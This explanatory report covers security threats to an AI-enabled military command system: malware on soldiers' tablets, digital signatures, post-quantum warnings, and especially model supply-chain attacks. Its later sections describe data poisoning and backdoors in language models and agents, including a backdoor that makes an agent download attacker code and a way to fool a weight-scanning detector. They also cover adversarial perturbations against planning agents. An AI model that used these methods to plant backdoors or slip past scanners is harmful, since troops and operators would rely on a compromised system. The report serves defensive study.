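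Later that month, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a technical analysis of malware aimed at Ukrainian soldiers' Android devices. According to the *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, the malware copied documents, photographs, message databases and files from Ukrainian military apps about once a day. It looked for new configuration files every ten minutes. It also took saved credentials and the device's location, mapped other devices on the local network every two days, and opened a hidden connection that let an operator control the device.

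Some of the stolen files contained VPN app settings, which might have helped an intruder get from the tablet to the network behind it. CISA considers the mapping of nearby devices a clear sign that the attackers meant to go further.

It is less clear how the malware got onto the devices. Installing it meant replacing one of Android's own system programs, which takes a high level of control over the device. Someone who captured a tablet may be able to get that control, which fits the SBU's explanation. The malware's effect is also uncertain. The SBU says it stopped the intruders from reaching sensitive information, while CISA describes a campaign in which Sandworm had already used the malware. Neither agency says how many devices were infected or connects the malware to a lost battle or failed operation.

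CISA rated the malware's sophistication as low to medium and found that the attackers had made little effort to hide it. They may not have needed to, since many Android devices have no intrusion detection software.

### Protecting a tablet that the enemy may capture

Device attestation lets a server check a tablet's software before giving it access. As the tablet starts up, a protected chip records a fingerprint of each program that loads. The server sends a random number, and the chip returns it with the fingerprints, signing both with a key stored inside the chip. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an answer recorded when the tablet was clean. The server then compares the fingerprints with an approved list. Attestation should catch the kind of change that Infamous Chisel made, if it covers the system program that was changed. But a tablet that the enemy captures intact will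 pass, because its software is unchanged.

The army then has to revoke the tablet's credentials. It does this on its own servers, so revocation works even if the captor has switched the tablet off. Revocation should also end any open session. Ahmad and colleagues list poorly protected sessions among 13 weaknesses of command systems, because an attacker who takes over a session can act as the logged-in user. But somebody has to report the loss first, and the crew of a destroyed vehicle may be unable to.

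Remote wiping is less dependable because the command to erase the data has to reach the tablet, and a captor can block the signal with a metal-lined bag. An army can instead set the tablet to lock itself if it has not checked in for some hours, though this also locks out a soldier whose radio the enemy is jamming.

Limiting the data stored on a device still helps when nobody has noticed that the device is missing. If a tablet keeps only the map of its own sector and the last few hours of reports, all encrypted, whoever captures it gets little even after breaking in. However, troops who lose their connection then have less stored data to work with.

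These measures do not cover Signal or other apps that the army does not run. Revoking a captured phone's military credentials does not unlink an enemy computer from the soldier's Signal account, and Black points out that no central tool exists to spot newly linked devices. Black advises users to check their list of linked devices regularly, lock their screens with long passwords and be wary of unexpected QR codes. A unit can also remove a missing soldier's account from its group chats, which takes seconds but depends on someone remembering to do it.

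### What a digital signature proves

Suppose a scout reports three tanks at a crossroads. The scout's tablet holds a private key, which is a secret number. Other units have the matching public key and a certificate that ties that key to the scout.

1. The tablet adds the time and a serial number to the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
2. It puts the whole text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short number. Changing one digit of the grid reference gives a completely different number.
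3. It combines this number, the hash, with the private key to produce the signature, and sends the signature with the report.
4. The receiving unit's software calculates the hash of the report that arrived and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it.

RSA, one of the most common signature methods, uses remainders. If the hash is h, the signature is s = h^d mod n, where d is the private key and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The receiver knows n and another public number, e, and checks that s^e mod n equals h.

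In a small example, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. A report with the hash 4 gets the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The receiver calculates 16^3 mod 33, gets 4, and accepts the report. If an enemy changes the grid reference and the hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches. To make a new one, the enemy needs d, which is easy to work out for anyone who knows the two prime factors of n. These are easy to find for 33 (3 and 11), but in real use n usually has more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor such a number in a useful time on today's computers.

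A valid signature shows that somebody with the scout's private key signed exactly this text, but not that there were three tanks. A scout or sensor that mistakes inflatable decoys for tanks will sign a false report, and a captor with an unlocked tablet can sign any report.

When NGC2's data layer combines the scout's report with a drone image into a single map symbol, it creates new data that neither the scout nor the drone has signed. The merging software can sign the symbol, but the reader must then trust that software. Keeping the original signed reports attached lets an analyst who doubts the symbol trace it back to them.

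### Gateways between classification levels

Armies keep secret and unclassified data on separate networks, but a command system has to move data between them. Drone video may arrive on an unclassified network and be needed on a secret one, while an order drafted on the secret network has to reach a gun crew's tablet. These transfers can bring malware into the secret network or leak secrets from it.

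For upward traffic, an army can use a data diode, hardware that passes data in only one direction. One design is a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at the lower end and only a receiver at the upper end. Malware may still get through, but it cannot send stolen files back down the same cable. The sender gets no confirmation that anything arrived, so it may have to transmit important data more than once.

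Downward traffic needs a filter that checks the message's classification label and whether each field has a permitted form, then builds a new message from the permitted fields and drops everything else. This suits a fire order, which is mostly a grid reference, an ammunition type and a time. Free text is much harder to filter because a sentence can reveal a secret without containing any forbidden word, and image files can hide data that no viewer would notice. A person may have to review such material, but the 4th Infantry Division's figure of under four minutes per target leaves little time for that.

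A gateway, like a signature, cannot show whether data is true, so it will pass a false coordinate in the correct format. It also depends on correct labels, as zero trust does. Because the gateway is a bottleneck, an attacker who overloads it can stop orders from reaching the guns without breaking into either network.

### The December 2026 warnings about encryption

Digital signatures, and the methods two devices use to agree on a secret key over an open link, depend on mathematical problems that are too hard for today's computers. A large quantum computer could solve the problems now in common use. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore published post-quantum standards based on different problems.

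On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026), which sets the encryption rules for the most sensitive US government networks, told the owners of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It did so partly because of quantum computers and partly because AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use.

Three days later, two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at both had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming error will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are bringing forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

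They have not named the algorithms, published their methods or given exact dates for the discoveries. The computing power needed for an attack is also not public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Most older public-key encryption uses one of the two, so his advice is a sensible precaution but does little to identify the flaw. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times has reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA.

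The joint statement makes clear that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the papers Anthropic published, the same week as the NSA's call, on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Some early coverage confused the two. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's call to the lattice papers. Those papers do not break the new standards in practice, but Anthropic said they had left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. An army would be wise to buy equipment whose algorithms it can replace a second time, which the NSA also recommends.

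The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither assurance fully addresses the risk from foreign intelligence services that spend heavily on breaking a few military links. Nothing published suggests that any has succeeded.

### What the warnings mean for command links

The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt once they can. A fire order is of little use to the enemy a day later, but war plans, informants' names and the weights of an AI model sent to a field unit can stay valuable for years. The case for switching early to quantum-resistant encryption is strongest for links that carry such material.

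Forged signatures would do more harm during a battle. An enemy who could work out the scout's private key from the public one could send false reports and orders that pass every check. The enemy could also sign hostile versions of firmware, the built-in software that runs a radio or tablet. Many devices check new firmware with an algorithm fixed in the hardware, and the NSA warns that this algorithm may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If it can't be updated, the army would have to replace the device, as Viasat had to replace modems.

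Some military links are probably less exposed, because a radio that uses secret keys loaded in advance does not need public-key methods to agree on a key. NGC2, however, relies on cloud services, private 5G and commercial applications, which generally use public-key methods. The Army has not said which algorithms protect which links.

The new signatures are also much larger. At the strength the NSA requires, a signature under ML-DSA, the main new standard, takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature it replaces. On an old radio link that carries 2,400 bits per second, sending the signature alone would take about 15 seconds instead of a third of a second. Units could sign reports in batches to save capacity, but the earliest report in each batch would have to wait for the others.

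From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, Otto reports, and an executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points to a tension between the NSA's urgent tone and its six-step list, which begins with an inventory. But an inventory is hard to avoid, because an army cannot replace encryption it does not know it has. The inventory could take a long time for NGC2, since so many companies contribute to it. The software bills of materials that the Pentagon now requires should help, but they do not always show which algorithms each component uses.

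## Tampering with a model before it is deployed

Logins and encryption protect a command system from people who try to break in while it is running, but not from a model that an attacker altered months before the army installed it.

A model that picks out vehicles in drone video, for example, goes through about six stages before and after a headquarters starts using it, and different people can interfere at each stage.

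1. Engineers collect images. An enemy who knows where the drones fly can stage vehicles for them to film. Anyone who controls a website from which the engineers download pictures can swap the pictures.
2. People label the images, and some of them may work for a contractor. A labeller who keeps marking one type of missile launcher as a lorry teaches the model to make the same mistake.
3. The engineers choose a base model, which another organisation has already trained on a large general collection. This saves a great deal of work, but the new model inherits whatever the base model learned, including anything hidden.
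4. They fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of military images. Someone with access to the training computers can add false examples, alter existing ones or change the training program itself.
5. They save the result as a file and send it to the units that need it. An attacker can replace the file on the way or hide a program inside it.
6. They send out updates, which repeat most of these steps, often with less time for checks. The Army's plan to let soldiers and developers adjust models near the front would move some of this work into the field.

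Some of these dangers are better established than others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the results of a US intelligence community research programme to find hidden behaviour in models. It reports real cases of malicious model files and insider theft, but no known use of hidden triggers outside the laboratory. The programme's detectors also found no coordinated attack among models from public repositories. That finding is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors miss a good deal.

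### How a backdoor gets into a model

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. Clumsy poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and its engineers will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because it changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a mark on a vehicle or an odd phrase in a report.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, L, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. To plant a backdoor, an attacker wants weights that make this total small:

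average of L(f(x), y) + λ × average of L(f(T(x)), y*)

The first part covers normal images, where x is an image, f(x) is the model's answer and y is the correct label. The second part covers images with the trigger, where T(x) is the same image with the trigger added and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The number λ sets how much the second part counts. Both parts can be small at once, because a model with millions of weights has enough capacity to learn one extra rule.

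An attacker who runs the training can choose λ directly. An attacker who can only secretly add some data gets much the same result, because the engineers reduce the ordinary loss over their whole dataset, and the poisoned images in it supply the second part of the formula. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested defences against datasets with 5% poison or less. Dishonest model builders can poison far more than that, so a defence that passed those tests may not stop them.

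Doctored inputs can also cause errors in a model that nobody has tampered with, but the attacker then has to find an existing weakness.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army tests two versions of its vehicle classifier on the same 10,000 images. The clean version labels 9,500 correctly. The other version labels 9,490 correctly, but it has a backdoor that makes it label any tank with three white squares on the turret as a lorry.

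The scores are 95.0% and 94.9%, and two untampered models from separate training runs could easily differ by more than that. None of the test images shows a tank with three white squares, so the test never activates the backdoor. Even if five did, they could lower the score by only 0.05 percentage points.

The enemy then paints the squares on 30 tanks. If the backdoor works 98% of the time, about 29 of them appear on the commander's map as lorries. Without the backdoor, the model would probably have mislabelled one or two. Planning software that reads the map might recommend a light raid on what looks like a supply column.

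A larger test set does not help much, because the attacker chose the trigger for its rarity. The testers would have to guess the pattern, which could be almost anything a camera can see.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Large language models looked fairly safe by that measure, because an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a dataset of hundreds of billions of words would have to plant hundreds of millions of them.

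*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) presents evidence against this view. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones generally received proportionally more text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team then tested whether the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger.

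The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their data, but this did not protect them. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

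The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to learn, and a headquarters would notice it. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading models. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data.

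In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three small models. They then put each model through a clean version of the usual further training and turned it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in normal work without any action by the attacker.

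With that trigger, the largest of the three models issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Before the further training, the poisoned versions of the largest model averaged 58.5% on general ability tests and the clean version averaged 58.3%, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor.

These results suggest that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. The main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests. That rate would still be a concern for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day, but it is much weaker than the gibberish result.

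*SilentCall* (2026) supports the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but its threshold is higher. In 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a working backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data. The study also found that the clean examples keep the backdoor hidden. If an attacker adds too many poisoned examples, the model misbehaves even without the trigger, which is easy to catch.

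### Clean data can make poison stronger

Adding correctly labelled data to a poisoned training set can make the attack more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the team later put the patch on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier read them as 7 only 9.8% of the time. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

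The likely explanation is that the classifier learns to associate the patch with the answer 7. The poisoned images alone don't show whether the patch or the digit determines the answer, because the patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4. But in the clean images, those digits appear without the patch and are not labeled 7.

An army that buys data might therefore train a trial model on a supplier's images, find nothing wrong, and then create a working backdoor by mixing those images with its own good ones. The experiments used small models, so it is unclear how often this would happen with a real military classifier. A sensible precaution is to test the model trained on the full mixture as well as each delivery on its own.

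### Getting poison into the data

Language models are exposed to tampering because developers train them on text from the open web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training dataset. At that rate, placing 250 documents in the dataset would take comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software could manage.

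Images can be even cheaper to poison. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which developers download the pictures. If an address's owner lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and put up different pictures. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one 400-million-image dataset this way at about $60.

A military vehicle classifier learns mostly from images that armed forces took themselves, so tampered data from the web is a threat mainly through the base model the classifier is built on. An enemy can still corrupt the military's own images by staging vehicles to be photographed or by working through a disloyal labeler. Good wartime images of rare equipment are also scarce, which may tempt engineers to accept whatever images they can get.

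### Model files that run code

A model file should contain little more than numbers, but some common formats, including Python's pickle format, can also hold instructions that the computer carries out while loading the file. An attacker can use them to hide ordinary malware in a model that may otherwise work perfectly. The malware then has whatever access the loading software has. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that loading such a model can be enough to run the attacker's code.

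Reese and colleagues cite the discovery of about 100 such files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They also describe a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a tampered model under a name slightly different from a well-known developer's, so that careless users would download it by mistake.

Malicious code hidden in a model file is one of the easier problems to fix. Engineers can require a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, and can first open any other file on an isolated computer. Malware scanners catch many known malicious programs. But none of these measures reveals a backdoor in the weights, because a file scanner can't distinguish backdoored weights from normal ones.

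### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gains white-box access to it. With the vehicle classifier's weights, an attacker can calculate how much each pixel of an image shifts the answer towards "tank" or "lorry", look for the smallest change to the image that changes the answer, and design camouflage around it. Without the weights, the attacker would have to send test images to the army's own system, which might log them.

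Someone who steals a model can also fine-tune the copy to add a backdoor, then try to get it installed as an update. The altered model would have the same size and design as the original and would behave normally in tests.

Insiders are a risk because they already have access. Reese and colleagues list several cases of alleged theft from technology companies, including that of a Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. Outsiders can get in through careless hosting. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reached private AI files belonging to customers of the software company SAP because SAP had misconfigured its shared servers.

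An army cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. It can train a replacement, but inputs that fool one model often fool another trained on similar data. Stolen training data is dangerous for the same reason. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) warns that an attacker can use it to build a substitute model. Encryption and strict limits on who may copy the weights reduce the risk, but every copy the Army sends to a field unit increases it.

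### Relying on a supplier's model

Some companies sell a model as a file that the customer keeps. Others run the model on their own servers and answer requests over a network, so the army never holds the weights.

A company that hosts a model can change it overnight. Suppose a staff has spent a month testing a language model that summarises intelligence reports. The supplier then improves the model for its other customers, and the new version leaves out the time of a sighting slightly more often. The staff is now using a version it has not tested, even though nobody has attacked the system. The DoD guide calls for reassessing supply-chain risk whenever a supplier releases updated functions, but this works only if the supplier announces the change.

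The company can also withdraw the model. It may retire an old version, go bankrupt, or object to how the armed forces use its product. This affects the headquarters in the same way as a successful attack on availability. US procurement law covers some of these risks, and a contract can require a fixed version and advance notice. An army can also keep a second model ready, but it has to test that model just as thoroughly, and the two may share a backdoor if they come from the same base model.

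The DoD guide recommends packaging models so that a team can roll back to an earlier version if a new one fails. Only the supplier can roll back a hosted model.

### Records of where data came from

A record of origin lists where each image came from, who labelled it and what engineers did to it afterwards. If the record also includes a hash of each image, as in a digital signature, software can detect later changes. This would expose images replaced through expired web addresses, as long as somebody recorded the hashes while the original images were still there.

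A record of where the data came from would not expose a picture that was misleading from the start. If the enemy parks painted lorries under a drone's flight path, the record will correctly show that an army drone took the picture on a certain date. A disloyal labeller's work would also have a valid record. Poisoned text is just as hard to detect, because much of Hu and colleagues' most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine repair, and a filter would have to catch almost all of it.

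Good records are probably most useful after tampering is discovered. Once investigators find that a labeller was dishonest, they can use the records to trace all the data that person handled and the models trained on it.

### Signed model files and bills of materials

A developer can sign a model file the same way a scout's tablet signs a report, and the receiving unit can check that nobody has changed the file since. This stops an attacker from swapping the file in transit. Signing takes little effort, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. But the signature will still be valid if the model already had a backdoor when the developer signed it, or if an attacker used a stolen key to sign an altered file.

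An AI bill of materials also records a model file's history. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries, published a minimum list of what one should contain. The list has seven groups of entries, covering the document itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. For each model, the supplier should give the producer, the version, a hash of the file and the earlier model it was derived from, and for each dataset, a hash, the source, and how the data was collected and labelled.

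As with ordinary software, if a popular base model turns out to have a backdoor, an army can use the list to quickly find every system derived from it.

The guidance is voluntary, and it allows "unknown" as an entry where whoever compiles the list cannot get at the model file, so the most useful entry may be missing for a hosted model. A supplier can also list a poisoned dataset without knowing it is poisoned. The working group warns that a bill of materials is "not sufficient" and recommends linking it to tools that track known flaws. It considered but left out an entry for how much a system can decide on its own, which would have helped a commander judge how urgently to disconnect a suspect model.

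In July 2026, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners updated their advice on software bills of materials in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The update also covers AI software, according to the trade article *CISA Releases Updates for Software BOMs*.

### Scans for backdoors

Engineers can examine the model itself instead of trusting its history. The TrojAI teams mainly tried two methods. One looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights, which is quick but works poorly on large models. The other works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger. It was more successful, but it needs much more computing power, and a method that worked on images often failed on text.

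The teams also had trouble with false alarms, because a model can learn shortcuts that nobody planted but that act much like backdoors. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows standing on grass may report a cow wherever there is grass. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a backdoor, so a military user may not care much whether the weakness is deliberate. The distinction does matter to an investigator trying to find out whether a traitor tampered with the model.

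Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the examples used to poison them. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment has an unusually strong effect on the model's answers. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a hosted model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that subtly alters a different plan each time would be harder to find.

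Scans also tend to do worse once the attacker knows about them. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the trigger from the weights of two small language models in all 14 ordinary cases. When the attacker left the scanned part of the model untouched during training and filled it with misleading numbers, the method failed in all 16 cases, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

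An army that scans a base model for backdoors on delivery should scan it again after its own training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the customer fine-tunes the model. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is studying attacks on battlefield AI in its SABER programme, which may show how well such checks work in practice.

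### Retraining from trusted data

If engineers suspect a backdoor, they can try to remove it by training the model further on data they trust. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, such training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived several rounds of it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) states that nobody yet knows an effective way to remove a backdoor that a language model learned in fine-tuning, and Reese and colleagues also consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Even if tests no longer find the backdoor after further training, engineers cannot be sure it is gone.

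Retraining from scratch is more reliable, provided that the new data is clean. This is slow but realistic for a vehicle classifier. No army has enough trusted text of its own to retrain a large language model, and the computing would be very expensive, so the Army will probably have to keep building on commercial base models that it cannot fully check.

Hu and colleagues therefore think it more practical to control what an agent can do than to guarantee clean data. They suggest least privilege, a check on each command before it runs, and human approval for risky commands. These controls could stop an agent from downloading a hostile program, whatever the trigger was. They would not help with the vehicle classifier, because its backdoor only makes it label a tank as a lorry and never issues a command.

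## False data fed to prediction and planning models

A model that nobody has tampered with will still give wrong answers if its input is false. An enemy who wants planning software to send a brigade to the wrong valley can go about it in three ways:

- Deceive the sensor, so that a genuine photograph shows a fake tank.
- Alter the data between the sensor and the model, so that a real tank moves five kilometres on the map.
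- Calculate an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input that makes a model answer wrongly. The change still has to reach the model, either as a pattern in front of a camera or as an edit to the data.

### Deceiving the sensor

Some recent decoys seem to be aimed at software. In August 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that match camera images against a stored picture. Moore said that "a lot of computer vision models" would struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on it, according to The Defense Post. Neither article reports whether the tyres saved any aircraft, but they cost almost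 nothing and the crews did not need to know anything about the model.

Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* describes Russian vehicles with bold stripes that might hide them from Ukrainian drones that use AI. The stripes resemble the dazzle camouflage of the First World War. Experts told Chapple that any vivid pattern would work only briefly. That makes sense, because developers can add pictures of striped trucks to the training data.

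Other decoys are meant to be noticed. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports mannequins in Russian trenches. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes dummy launchers placed in plain view near well-hidden real ones.

Sensors that receive signals can also be fed false data. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can make a drone miscalculate its position, and the drone will then report the wrong location for every target. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening.

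Thirty decoy tanks and a few hours of staged radio traffic could make a prediction model forecast an attack that nobody is planning, whereas a single decoy only adds one false tank to the map. Signature checks would not detect the deception because the reports would all carry valid signatures.

### Altering data in transit

An intruder who gets around the digital signatures, for instance by controlling the software that merges reports, can edit the data directly. Large edits are risky because someone may notice, for example, that a tank battalion is missing. A calculated perturbation can change the model's answer while leaving the data looking much the same.

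### How a calculated perturbation works

The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε·sgn(∇L)

Here x is the original input, such as the pixel values of an image, and x' is the altered version. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value rises. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each rate, as +1 or −1 (or 0 if the pixel has no effect). ε sets the size of the step, so no pixel changes by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 limits each change to a tenth of the range.

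The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps a model's weights fixed and changes its input data to increase the loss, the measure of error that training adjusts the weights to reduce. It needs only one gradient calculation, so it is quick, but the attacker needs the model's weights or a good imitation of the model.

A simple linear score shows why such small changes matter. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

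score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs. With an average absolute weight of 0.001 and an ε of 0.1, the score falls by 65,536 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 6.6, although each pixel contributes only 0.0001. Under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, a fall of that size can reduce the model's confidence that the image shows a tank from 97% to 5%.

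Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less than an attack does, because most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, random changes of plus or minus 0.1 typically shift the score by about 0.03. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail badly under attack. Over small steps, neural networks are often close enough to linear for the attack to work on them too.

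### The StarCraft experiments

The Army Research Laboratory has used the strategy game StarCraft II to train what it calls an artificial commander. According to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), the lab chose a game because it could find no military simulator with all the features it needed. In these simulations, the trained commanders clearly outperformed both humans and a baseline that followed Army doctrine.

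*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023), a study by Purdue University and the laboratory, tested how false data affects such a commander in two scenarios. In TigerClaw, which Army experts designed, a friendly Blue tank force must cross a dry riverbed with only two usable crossing points and defeat the Red defenders. In the other, set on a map of the National Training Center (NTC) in California, Blue defends Fort Irwin.

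The commander received a 256-by-256 map image and 287 other numbers, such as the units' health and positions. It directed five groups: tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and aviation. For each group, it could do nothing or order an attack towards one of nine areas of the map. It gained 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and lost 10 for each Blue one. In TigerClaw, it also gained points for crossing the riverbed.

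The team trained commanders with two standard algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. A3C runs many copies of the software in parallel and pools what they learn, and PPO limits how much each round of training can change the software's behaviour. The attacker had white-box access to the commander's network, could intercept and alter every observation before the commander received it, and used FGSM to calculate the changes. The team ran 100 simulated battles at each setting.

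The median reward usually fell steeply even at an ε of 0.05 or 0.08. The team judged 0.1 the best compromise between damage and secrecy, and larger changes added little damage. Results at small ε varied considerably between battles, so the attacker could not count on winning any given battle.

At an ε of 0.1 in TigerClaw, the PPO commander often sent its units to parts of the map where there was no enemy. Some groups moved back and forth around one spot. Blue's aviation, which was critical to winning, ended with 2% of its health on average, while Red's aviation kept 77%. In the NTC scenario, Blue retreated to the bottom of the map instead of attacking the advancing enemy. Blue lost only slightly more units than usual because the two sides hardly met, so a casualty count alone would not have revealed the adversarial attack.

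In three of the four combinations of scenario and algorithm, small changes to the map image alone did about as much harm as small changes to the whole input, while small changes to the other 287 numbers did little. This roughly matches the linear example, since the image gives the attacker over 200 times as many values to alter.

The A3C commander in TigerClaw lost relatively little reward even at larger values of ε, but it had also scored poorly without any attack. The researchers then stopped a PPO commander's training early, when it was about equally bad, and found that it resisted the attack too. Both commanders gave nearly the same orders whatever the input, which made them hard to mislead with a false map but also too unresponsive to be useful.

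This is more a warning about a type of software than a forecast for NGC2. Red followed a fixed script, no officer reviewed the orders before the units carried them out, and the commander had no training against attacks.

### Later attacks need less knowledge

The white-box assumption is the easiest part of the study to object to, because an enemy is unlikely to have the planner's weights unless somebody steals them. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need the weights. The attacker records what a team of software agents observes and how the agents act, then trains models to imitate them. It calculates perturbations on the imitations and uses them on the original agents. At each step, it picks the one agent whose mistake would do the most damage.

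In two StarCraft battles with eight or nine friendly units, the victims' win rate fell from 100% to 0%. Agents that had trained against attacks also fell to 0%, from 91% and 94%. Larger teams held up a little better, with the win rate falling from 94% to 28% in a battle of 27 units against 30. A tool that looks for abnormal actions had trouble spotting the attack. In the StarCraft battles, it scored between 0.36 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect.

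This attack requires more access than the term "black-box" suggests. The attacker never sees the weights, but it needs a record of the agents' inputs and outputs, and full control of their actions while it learns which mistakes do the most damage. An enemy could perhaps get this access by running a captured copy of the software in its own simulator, but getting it to a system on a classified network would be much harder.

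Other researchers have improved how attacks choose which mistakes to cause. FGSM and similar methods push the model away from its preferred action at a single moment. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes newer attackers that learn by trial and error which sequence of mistakes does the most harm over time. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes attacks that had already worked on single agents trained to respect safety limits, without a telltale drop in reward, the usual performance score. A unit that monitors only its planner's score could miss such an attack.

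An enemy may be able to mislead a model without tampering with its data. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) recounts earlier work in which an opponent beat trained agents by behaving in ways that exploited their weaknesses, even though the agents had practised against copies of themselves. An army could in principle do the same to a planner through its own movements. It would need a model to practise against, which is another reason to guard copies of the planner.

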